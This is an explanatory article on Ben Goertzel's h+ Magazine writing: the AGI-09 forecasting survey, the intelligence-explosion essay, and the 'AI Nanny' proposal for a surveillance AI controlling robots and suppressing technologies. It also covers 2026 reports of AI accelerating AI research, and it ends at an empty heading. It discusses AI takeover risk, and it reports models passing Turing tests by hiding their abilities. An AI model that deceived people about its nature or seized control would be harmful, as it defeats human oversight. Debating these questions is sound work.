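# Ben Goertzel's writing and interviews on artificial general intelligence in h+ Magazine

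## Goertzel, Humanity+ and the magazine

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career trying to build machines that think as broadly as people do. He began writing for h+ Magazine, a publication about transhumanism, in 2008 and edited it for a while. His pieces there include a survey of when experts expected human-level AI, an essay arguing that such AI would soon lead to far smarter AI, a proposal for a temporary machine guardian that he called an "AI Nanny", and many interviews.

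Four terms recur in all of them. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. IEET's *Join Us At H+ Summit at Harvard* (2010), an announcement from the conference's organisers, lists confinement to one planet among the constraints they hoped to escape.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), Goertzel explained that engineers building a chess program or a search engine know the task and setting beforehand and fit the system to them, while engineers who want human-level AI have to plan for a broad range of both. He thought the choice of setting shaped the mind so strongly that one had to design the two together. *How Long Till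 Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the goal more simply for h+ readers as something like C3PO, a machine that one could talk to and that was at least as smart as its makers.

The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people cause changes too fast and deep to foresee. The magazine's first editor, R. U. Sirius, took his definition from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He told Gillespie in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity* that AI would first match people, then pass them, and keep raising its own intelligence until people were to it as worms are to us. That last stage, in which machines improve the design of machines, is called an intelligence explosion.

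Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably keeps goals good for people, even as it changes itself. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, defined Friendly AI research as the problem of ensuring that the first self-improving machines are friendly to humans and stay so. In October 2013 Goertzel told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that this definition contained "an awful lot of assumptions". He preferred to ask how to raise the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values while AI and its allied technologies advance past the human level. He admitted that the two questions sound alike, but his leaves room for work unrelated to self-improving machines. He also doubted that the word "Friendly"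 would catch on with academics, and leaned towards "beneficial".

### Building AGI, and a field around it

Goertzel earned his doctorate in mathematics rather than AI because he found the AI taught in computer science departments in the 1980s too narrow. In the late 1990s he was chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company where, according to his CV, he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers and helped raise $21 million. He then started Novamente, an AI software firm, and in 2008 founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that combines several AI methods around a shared store of knowledge. He also held a research post at the Singularity Institute. He was an adviser to it by June 2011 and still was in 2013, so the staff members he argued with were his colleagues.

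The label "AGI" came out of a book that Goertzel began compiling around 2002, with chapters from ambitious researchers. Its working title was "Real AI", but he thought that too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt it lacked pizazz but used it, and learned only afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase before.

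In 2005 Goertzel began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality and whom he had persuaded that AGI was a good route to it. Klein tried to raise money for AGI from investors, failed, and decided that the subject needed a higher profile first. The two held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, largely at Klein's expense. The first full AGI conference took place in Memphis in 2008, and the conference has been held annually since. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed him how many researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. He also acknowledged that a main goal of his was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects.

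This history affects how one reads the h+ pieces. Goertzel recruited researchers for the first workshop from his own circle, which he called fairly small, and he and his co-authors later conducted their survey at the second conference, in Washington in 2009. The specialists they surveyed knew the problem well, but they had, at the very least, chosen to attend a meeting about building AGI, so they were a poor sample of what AI researchers in general believed.

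Goertzel himself was confident. In 2011 he told Dambrot that he thought he knew how to build a human-level thinking machine, though he could be wrong, and guessed that following his plan for about a decade would be enough. Almost exactly ten years later, his CV of May 2021 still described OpenCog as a platform "aimed at" advanced AGI. He had made the guess conditional on somebody carrying out the plan, which gives him a defence, though not a strong one.

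### From PDF to website

Humanity+ began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association and was changing its name when it started the magazine in October 2008. Boing Boing (2008) carried the organisation's announcement of a web-based quarterly, free as a PDF, on the technologies "challenging and overcoming human limitations". The organisation had hired Sirius (real name Ken Goffman) as editor. He had co-founded *Mondo 2000*, a glossy early-1990s cyberculture magazine. According to KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008), the intended readers were college students and young professionals.

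Accounts of who published the early issues seem to contradict each other, but taking them issue by issue resolves most of the contradictions. The first issue's masthead lists Humanity Plus as publisher, and so does Sirius's note under his editorial. (KurzweilAI called James Clement the publisher, but the masthead only thanks him.) Better Humans LLC published the second issue, and its press release of March 2009 survives as Nanowerk's *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are* (2009). Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*, an archive wiki entry, gives the same sequence, with Humanity+ publishing the first issue, Better Humans the next four, and Humanity+ again from 2010. The nonprofit that "took over" in 2010 was therefore resuming publication of a magazine it had started.

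The magazine had five issues, dated 2008 and 2009. Each appeared as a PDF, and one was also sold in shops as a printed magazine. The first issue was a PDF, and Clement was still hoping for a print version by the second or third, although Humanity+ now says on its website, under *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications*, that the magazine "started in glossy print" and moved online.

The magazine stopped on 1 June 2010 and came back on 20 July as a website without numbered issues, published by Humanity+. Its first items included an interview with Yudkowsky. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) reported that Sirius was staying on as editor and quoted him on how exciting it was to continue.

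When he left is less clear. One common account ends his editorship in May 2010, but that is hard to reconcile with what he said in July, and it most likely mistakes the pause for his departure. By 7 May 2011, *R.U. Sirius*, a biography by the podcaster Danaylov (2011), described the job in the past tense and mentioned a website he was about to launch. When that site, Acceler8or, appeared, the blog Technoccult introduced him as "current (?) editor of H+". He probably left in the ten months after the relaunch, but the exact month is uncertain.

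After him, Anarchivism lists Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Goertzel and Peter Rothman as chief editors. The order of the names is weak evidence for who followed whom, because the entry gives no dates for them and its table of issues dates the second issue to autumn 2009 but the third to spring 2009.

### Goertzel's offices

Goertzel contributed to the magazine from the start. He was working for Humanity+ itself by December 2010, when he co-chaired its conference at Caltech. By June 2011 he was its chairman, according to Dambrot, who interviewed him at another Humanity+ conference. An undated biography in Singularity Weblog's *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity* also lists him as chairman, along with a job at the biotech firm Genescient that he held only in 2010 and 2011. He may therefore have become chairman some months before June 2011.

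The best evidence of Goertzel's editorship is a catalogue entry by Cliff Joslyn, whom he interviewed. *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain* (Joslyn, 2012) describes Goertzel as "an old friend and editor of the H+ electronic journal". The entry is dated 24 January 2012 but was revised in August 2013, so the description could date from the revision. Goertzel was vice chairman of Humanity+ in October 2013. He was chairman again by 2019, when the Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* introduced him as chairman to its conference audience, and he still listed the post in May 2021.

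The February 2010 survey appeared during the Better Humans period, when Sirius was editor, more than a year before the first date on which Goertzel is known to have been chairman. The essay on the intelligence explosion appeared in March 2011, when his status is uncertain. The AI Nanny article followed in August 2011, two months after Dambrot's interview, when he was almost certainly chairman. At least one interview, Joslyn's, seems to date from his time as editor.

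From 2011 the magazine was not an independent source on Goertzel's ideas, because he chaired the organisation that published it and edited it for part of that time. The organisation's press also published several of his books, including a collection of the interviews. These ties don't make his arguments better or worse, but readers who want to know what people outside the movement thought of them need other sources.

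### The magazine's outlook

In his editorial for the first issue of H+ Magazine (2008), Sirius complained that none of the strangers he had told about his work on a transhumanist webzine had known what he meant, including people at Google and Microsoft. He thought this mattered because longer lives, engineered genes, better drugs and advanced AI were all arriving at about the same time and would affect one another. He believed that a public that met them one by one would experience the near future as a series of unconnected shocks, so the magazine would show them together. In a note below the editorial, he added that its general mission was to spread transhumanist ideas, but that it would also run dissent and "darker visions", since anything less would be dishonest.

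This is open advocacy. Soon after the launch, the interviewer in io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall* asked Sirius why he dwelt on how cool the future would be when other futurists were writing about its dangers. "Humanity+ hired me to emphasize transhumanism," he said, adding that if someone had hired him to edit a magazine about oncoming crises, people would be asking why he was so gloomy. He had also put the issue together some months before the financial crisis. The next issue was to cover energy, water and scarcity, and it came out under the theme "Is The Future Cancelled".

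He was less enthusiastic than the magazine's tone suggested. He told io9 that he was a bit sceptical of the Singularity and was the last person to believe in any doctrine of inevitability. He thought transhumanists in general now put much more weight on caution than they once had. The public claims about the magazine's readership come from Sirius and his publisher, and they count clicks or downloads rather than readers. Sirius gave a figure for clicks on the PDF, which the press release a few months later called downloads.

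Goertzel's article in that first issue also mixed hope with reservations. Its subject was the iCub, a humanoid robot from a research consortium with European Union funding, whose designs anyone could copy and alter. He began by observing that humanoid robotics was advancing very slowly and that AI software "isn't exactly zooming along" either. He argued that companies, governments and universities were all underfunding the robots, and that open-source development might be a way around that, as it had been for web browsers. He liked the iCub's dexterous hands, which its designers had chosen because they believed that human thought grows largely out of handling objects. But he pointed out that it isn't hard to make a robot play the drums for a video, and that an earlier open-source humanoid, Japan's PINO, had never caught on. He said it was too soon to know whether the iCub would.

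Critics mostly noticed the magazine's enthusiasm. Shanks (2008), in *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, found the first issue "full of happy talk" and noted that its only two advertisers were a life-extension foundation and a cryonics company. He wondered whether that autumn, during a financial crash, was a good time to rebrand the fantasies of the 1990s. His point about tone is fair, though the issue also included a long interview with the novelist Charles Stross, who was rude enough about transhumanists that Sirius felt he had to respond on io9.

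A blogger for The New Atlantis (2010), a journal often critical of transhumanism, made a sharper complaint about Goertzel himself, over his talk at the H+ Summit at Harvard. It was the last talk of the first day, 12 June 2010 (Scarlato, 2010, *Day 1 Afternoon of H+ Summit*). The blogger thought most of it was boilerplate. Near the end, Goertzel mentioned ethics, which the blogger believed no other speaker had done that day. He said that the developments he was describing raised important ethical questions, which might make a good subject for another talk, but that he had no time for them in this one. The blogger added that nobody seemed to have time for them.

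Goertzel then discussed a "global brain" and AIs far beyond human intelligence, which he found scary but not bad. Someone in the audience shouted that it would be bad if the machines decided to wipe people out like parasites. Goertzel replied that we would still be part of them. Someone else called out, "What you mean 'we,' human?", which The New Atlantis used as its headline.

The post is a hostile observer's live notes on one talk, so it is weak evidence of what Goertzel believed about risk. Fourteen months later he published a whole article on how to stop advanced technology from destroying people. Still, the heckler had found a real gap, because "We will be part of them" is reassuring only if people do merge with the machines and the machines continue to want them there. In the exchange as the blogger recorded it, Goertzel gave no reason to expect either.

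## When human-level AI would arrive, and what would follow

In February 2010, four months before Goertzel spoke at Harvard, the magazine published his survey of AGI specialists about when human-level AI might arrive. He followed it in March 2011 with an essay, written with fellow AGI researcher Richard Loosemore, about what would happen once AI reached that level.

### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: conversing well enough to pass as a person (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science of Nobel Prize quality, and surpassing human intelligence. For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident AI would reach it. They answered once assuming ordinary funding and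 once assuming AGI received $100 billion a year.

Eleven of the 21 were at universities, including six PhD students. Eight more did research at companies or independent institutes. The other two were a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

The magazine gave the dates as charts, and the numbers people usually quote come from the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). According to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, the median respondent saw a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Answers varied widely. One blogger who counted those in the chart by Goertzel and colleagues found that 11 respondents expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine answered "never".

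The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but not on the order of the other three: passing the Turing test, passing a third-grade exam and doing Nobel-quality science. Some thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine capable of great science would still have to fake human irrationality and emotion, and hide how much better than people it was at some things. Another respondent expected advances in language processing to let AI pass a third-grade exam early, without being as intelligent as a third grader.

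Most of them doubted that $100 billion a year would help much, and it moved their estimated dates by only a few years, though a typo had led some of them to read the sum as $1 billion. Several thought so much money would slow progress, because researchers would turn to administration and to getting rich. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed a single idea. They favored giving modest grants to many groups. One respondent, writing on his own blog about the article by Goertzel and colleagues, called the $100 billion "a little rich" and thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million.

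Goertzel and his co-authors took these doubts to be sincere, since the respondents would themselves gain from more funding. That is reasonable, but a researcher with an unfashionable approach also has reason to fear a giant programme that backs someone else's.

Respondents also estimated the chance of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of them put it above 60% in all three cases. Most of the others thought the risk depended on who built the AGI, and they disagreed about whether to worry more about the machine or the people controlling it. The question did not define "negative-to-humanity", so the answers can't be taken as estimates of the chance of extinction. Even so, they are pessimistic for a group whose members were mostly trying to build AGI.

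AI Impacts thought that a group drawn from an AGI conference would probably lean towards early dates, and in the 2011 essay Goertzel and Loosemore called the group "an admittedly biased sample". The h+ article on the AGI-09 survey also cites an older poll, which suggests how large the bias was. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, pollsters asked academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those polled, 41% said it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2056, and another 41% said never. By contrast, the h+ article reported that most of the AGI-09 experts expected AGI fairly quickly, so Goertzel and his co-authors were wrong to write that their results agreed with the older poll "in broad terms".

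### How the forecasts have fared

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed the Turing test. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A language model has since passed in Finland too, although *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) cautions that a model that passes in one society may not pass in another.

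Jones and Bergen gave their interrogators five minutes, or 15 in a replication. AI Impacts notes that when some AGI-09 respondents asked which kind of test the survey meant, the surveyors told them to think of a one-hour version, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through trickery. A strict judge could therefore say that AI has not yet reached this milestone. If the shorter tests count, AI reached it 15 years before the median date. In that case the typical respondent was too cautious, although the blogger who had tallied the chart guessed that such a group would err towards over-optimism.

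The experiment also suggests that the respondents who said a machine would need to hide its abilities understood the test correctly but overestimated how hard the hiding would be, since GPT-4.5 needed only a prompt. It did so well only when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and without that instruction its score fell to 36%. Bergen explained that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying their knowledge.

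Seven of the 21 expected AI to do Nobel-quality work within 20 years. destinyland reported that figure on the technology site Slashdot in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, which drew 979 comments. Those seven now look right. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a human shared in the work, but few results in any science would better qualify as Nobel-quality.

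The forecast about the third-grade exam has also held up, including the warning that passing would not make a machine the equal of a child. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still predicting that in the following year AI would beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He was speaking with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Superhuman AI in the survey's sense has not arrived, so the one point of agreement about the order still stands.

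The respondents were less accurate about money. The systems that reached these milestones are large neural networks, which need enormous amounts of computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, describes how companies pay for that computing power. The leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, and more revenue buys more computing. The respondents had also strongly favoured designs that combine several methods, as OpenCog does, over relying on one. In their defence, the question was about spending in 2009, when nobody knew that very large neural networks would work so well and a dollar bought far less computing. A crash programme begun then might have wasted the money in the ways they feared.

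### The argument for an explosion

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) began with an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The futurist Anders Sandberg had recently posted a list of things that might slow this process down, and Loosemore and Goertzel set out to answer it.

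They assumed an AGI that understood its own design well enough to improve it, and left aside whether anyone could build one. Such a system would have to match the best human researchers, so a robot that could only run a household would not qualify. They said the intelligence explosion would begin on the day such a system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". Until then, they said, there would be only "growth as usual", because the speed and depth of human thought would still determine the rate of progress.

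They defined an explosion as a rise from the human level, which they wrote as 1H, to between 100H and 1,000H. They admitted that nobody had a precise measure of intelligence reaching that far, so they mostly described it as speed. A 1,000H scientist might go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They set no deadline, and thought that even a climb lasting a century would be "an explosion of sorts". This makes the thesis much easier to defend than the title suggests, but less useful to anyone deciding what to do, because, as they pointed out, governments would have time to adapt if the first AGI took five years to double its intelligence, but not if it took two months.

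They were inconsistent about how sure they were. Early on they wrote that too many factors interact for "any kind of reliable conclusion", but by the end they wrote that the step from human-level AGI to an intelligence explosion was no longer "a subject of serious doubt".

### Seven bottlenecks

Sandberg's list included slow economic growth and a shortage of investment, which Loosemore and Goertzel treated as one objection. They expected a working AGI to start a race between governments on the scale of the Apollo programme, and to bring in more money through its uses in software, finance and defence. They also expected investors to return to AGI before that, much as they had flocked to the internet in the late 1990s. This forecast was better than most of the AGI-09 group's opinions about money.

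Four more objections concerned hardware. If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, its makers could produce only a limited number of copies, and the ability to copy a trained expert is one of the main drivers of an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that hardware would get cheaper, so this would only make the explosion start more gradually. They didn't think slow links between machines would matter much, because research splits into many separate problems. Slow links inside one machine might limit its working memory and hence the depth of its thought, but it could still think faster than a human, since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond. They argued that the speed of light also left room for faster thinking, because electronic parts might run a thousand times faster than the brain's before distance became a problem. They saw no evidence that human thought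 relies on quantum computing, and if it did, they expected a short delay while engineers built quantum computers.

Together, these replies make a good case that physics allows a machine to think much faster than a person. They leave open whether research would speed up as much.

That gap matters most for the objection that even an AI able to read its own code might find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel expected such an AI to be a better programmer than any human, but their argument did not depend on this. They said the AI could leave its software alone and build faster hardware.

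Readers on the forum LessWrong were unconvinced. In the thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, one pointed out that chip design involves problems whose computation may grow explosively with size, so each hardware improvement might be harder to find than the last. Another said that an AI would have to achieve its first speed-up with the intelligence it started with, as human engineers do now, and nobody calls their work an intelligence explosion. Thinking for longer might help it read the existing literature faster, but would not give it new data. Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback therefore still faces the one remaining objection, that experiments are slow, because they expected an AI to need a laboratory to develop better hardware.

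### When thinking is no longer the slow part

Experiments limit how much a faster-thinking AI can speed up research, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and ten days of experiments that nobody can hurry. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about two hours, but the experiments still take ten days, so the whole project becomes roughly ten times faster.

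If a share *f* of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). With thinking 1,000 times faster, the project would reach even a hundredfold gain, the bottom of Loosemore and Goertzel's range, only if experiments that cannot be sped up took less than about 0.9% of the original time.

Their partial answer was that the share isn't fixed. A cleverer researcher might get the same information from a quick small-scale experiment instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. They also argued that any hard limit must be a long way off. Laboratories are short of good scientists, they said, and companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slowly physical processes run. If experiments already ran as fast as physics allows, science would have reached the limits of its talent and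 its experimental speed at the same time, a coincidence they found implausible.

The argument does show that experiments could run faster, if twice as many scientists would find ways to speed them up. But it doesn't show how much faster, and everything they say about the shortage of staff could be true of a laboratory whose experiments could go five times faster. A laboratory can also be short of people and equipment at once. A sensible manager divides the budget between them until an extra dollar on either does about equal good, and then more of either would help.

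AI companies now face this trade-off with computing power, which they need to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing is of no use without researchers to think of something worth running. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. By that formula, a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra computing multiplies progress by about 45. This result supports Loosemore and Goertzel more than the invented example does, but it still falls short of 100. The formula is meant for today's companies and may fail badly at such extremes.

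Kwa, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, applied similar reasoning to programming at Anthropic in 2026. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. A discussion of his analysis says output can at most double if that other work used to take half the time. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

### Bishop's commentary

Loosemore and Goertzel reprinted the essay as a book chapter in 2012, with a reply by the futurist Peter Bishop. Bishop left the engineering to others and questioned the assumption that an AGI would understand itself. People do not understand how their own minds work, he wrote, and they might build an AGI without understanding how it works either. For example, it might be a neural network, which has no readable program to explain its judgements.

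Bishop was right about the kind of machine, since the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that their makers only partly understand. But those systems already help to build their successors, so an AI may not need to understand itself very deeply to speed up AI research. His objection therefore weakens the essay's premise as stated but has little effect on its conclusion.

He also complained that they had never said how fast an explosion had to be. By his count, the only case of one intelligence creating another was humans creating AI, which was still hypothetical and had taken about 50,000 years. He added, "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" The complaint about speed is fair, but the 50,000 years are weaker evidence, because for almost all of that time nobody was trying to build an AI.

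### Evidence from 2026

Loosemore and Goertzel's "growth as usual" no longer describes the years before their AGI arrives. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

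The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. The estimate may not hold for messier work without clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

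Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the change, but he is concerned with the computing used for experiments. If AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments to match. Once he accounts for that purchase, AI's own share falls below half. This is a modern form of the bottleneck described in the essay, except that a company can overcome it by buying more computing while it has the money.

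Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the gains compound, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She also judged that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy, set at AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

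Erdil doubts that the compounding will go very far. He questions whether better AI can keep extracting more progress from a fixed stock of computing power, through many rounds of improvement, before the returns run out. He told Patel that the evidence was too thin for much confidence in this, and put the chance of it happening over the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

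A doubled pace of progress at one company is consistent with both views and falls far short of 100H. But Erdil's doubts are mostly about speed, and Loosemore and Goertzel did not commit to a particular speed. If full automation came in 2040 and machines then took several decades to reach 100H, Erdil would have been right to expect no early explosion, but there would still have been an explosion by Loosemore and Goertzel's definition.

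## The proposal for an AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a way to postpone an intelligence explosion, which he and Loosemore had called probable five months earlier. He suggested building an AGI mildly smarter than humans to police dangerous technology for up to 200 years, while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to reach it safely. h+ Magazine had published the essay by 17 August, when Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts on LessWrong. The copy on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies is dated 5 September.

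### The alternatives he rejected

Goertzel thought that something like the Singularity was probably near and that its outcome was "radically uncertain". He worried about technology going wrong by itself and about people misusing it. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first with the tools of 2011 and then with the tools available a couple of decades later.

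The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up only the most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce it, because regulators were slow and unsophisticated, and technology kept reducing the money, education and intelligence a person needed to cause great destruction. He suspected that enforcing Kurzweil's policy would require an AI Nanny.

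A broader halt, favoured by the writer Bill McKibben and the computer scientist Bill Joy, seemed even less practical to Goertzel. He wrote that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) made the case more fully six months later in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They argued that until some striking achievement convinces the public that AGI is close, governments can't ban it without also banning useful products, because nobody has a clear test for telling early AGI from ordinary AI. After such an achievement, AGI would look too valuable to give up, and cheating on a ban would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might even be worse than none, since the work would move to countries that cared less about safety.

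In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) agree that no society has permanently given up a technology with so many uses. But they report the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that governments could regulate chip factories, which are few, expensive and impossible to build in secret. Goertzel and Pitt wrote mainly about the difficulty of policing software, so their argument does not rule this out.

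Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and friend of Goertzel's, believed that machines would almost inevitably make people obsolete, and he encouraged people to accept this if the machines were more intelligent and perhaps more ethical. He thought that hoping to keep up by merging with them was a delusion, because the known laws of physics would in principle allow a grain of sand to compute far more than the whole human race. The human part of a hybrid mind would soon be irrelevant. Goertzel answered that an accident could destroy all intelligence on Earth, leaving no successor to people. This risk gives even someone with de Garis's values a reason for caution, but it does not answer his argument against merging. That argument also undercuts what Goertzel had told his heckler at Harvard, that people would be part of the machines.

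### His case against Friendly AI

Goertzel accepted that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would offer "the best of both worlds" if it existed, but complained that nobody had any idea how to build it. It seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while a series of moderate ones might be enough for human-level AI or artificial organisms, so the dangers would arrive before Friendly AI did.

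Goertzel and Pitt gave three reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AI friendly. The proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need a formal definition of friendliness, although moral philosophers have long failed to formalise human morality. And if the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, someone would have to formalise those too, without a complete theory of physics. They said they would love to be wrong, but in the meantime they preferred to look for ways to improve the odds.

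They also criticised coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for a specialised AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Their example is a man who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would disregard the longing because the man aspires to nonviolence. Goertzel had proposed an alternative that would disregard it because few people share it and it fits badly with other human values.

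Goertzel and Pitt argued that programmers could implement Yudkowsky's idea in many ways and would have to make subtle personal judgements to choose among them. They also saw no strong reason to expect that people's extrapolated wishes would converge. They wanted people to reconcile their differences themselves by exploring detailed future scenarios with those they disagreed with, as opponents had done in South Africa at the end of apartheid.

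### What the Nanny would be

Goertzel's Nanny would be perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he described as not too dramatic a difference. It would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve its goals, and its makers would program these in from the start:

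- a strong inhibition against changing its programmed goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
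- a duty to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals.

He called this a simplified sketch rather than a design. A commenter called jimrandomh pointed out under Althaus's post that two of the duties conflict. The Nanny would have to suppress work on threatening technologies, but the more intelligent AI meant to take over from it would be one, and someone would have to research and test it. Carl Shulman suggested that the Nanny should stop only unauthorised or unsupervised research. That removes the contradiction, but it also lets the Nanny decide who may work on its replacement.

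Goertzel was not consistent about the deadline either. The phrase "within 200 years" allows an early handover, but when someone asked what would happen if people learned to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years, he agreed that they would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience.

### The five premises

Goertzel based his argument on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
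2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a positive Singularity.
5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

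The first four claims are empirical and the fifth is normative. He thought recent trends strongly supported the first three, and he called the fourth "commonsensical". From all five he concluded that trying to build a Nanny was probably a good idea. He treated the chance of success as a separate matter, though he believed a couple of decades might be enough if people made an effort like the Manhattan Project.

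The conclusion needs at least two more premises. One is that the Nanny itself would be unlikely to cause a disaster. The other is that its makers could finish it before somebody else finished an AGI without its restraints. One reader of the IEET copy called that race "a real coin toss". In the essay, Goertzel compared the Nanny's difficulty only with that of a Friendly AI. By February 2012, he and Pitt were conceding that a Nanny might be no easier to build than an AGI that improved itself dramatically and unpredictably. They imagined two teams starting with separate copies of the same code, possibly OpenCog's, and racing to build one or the other.

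### Is a Nanny easier than a Friendly AI?

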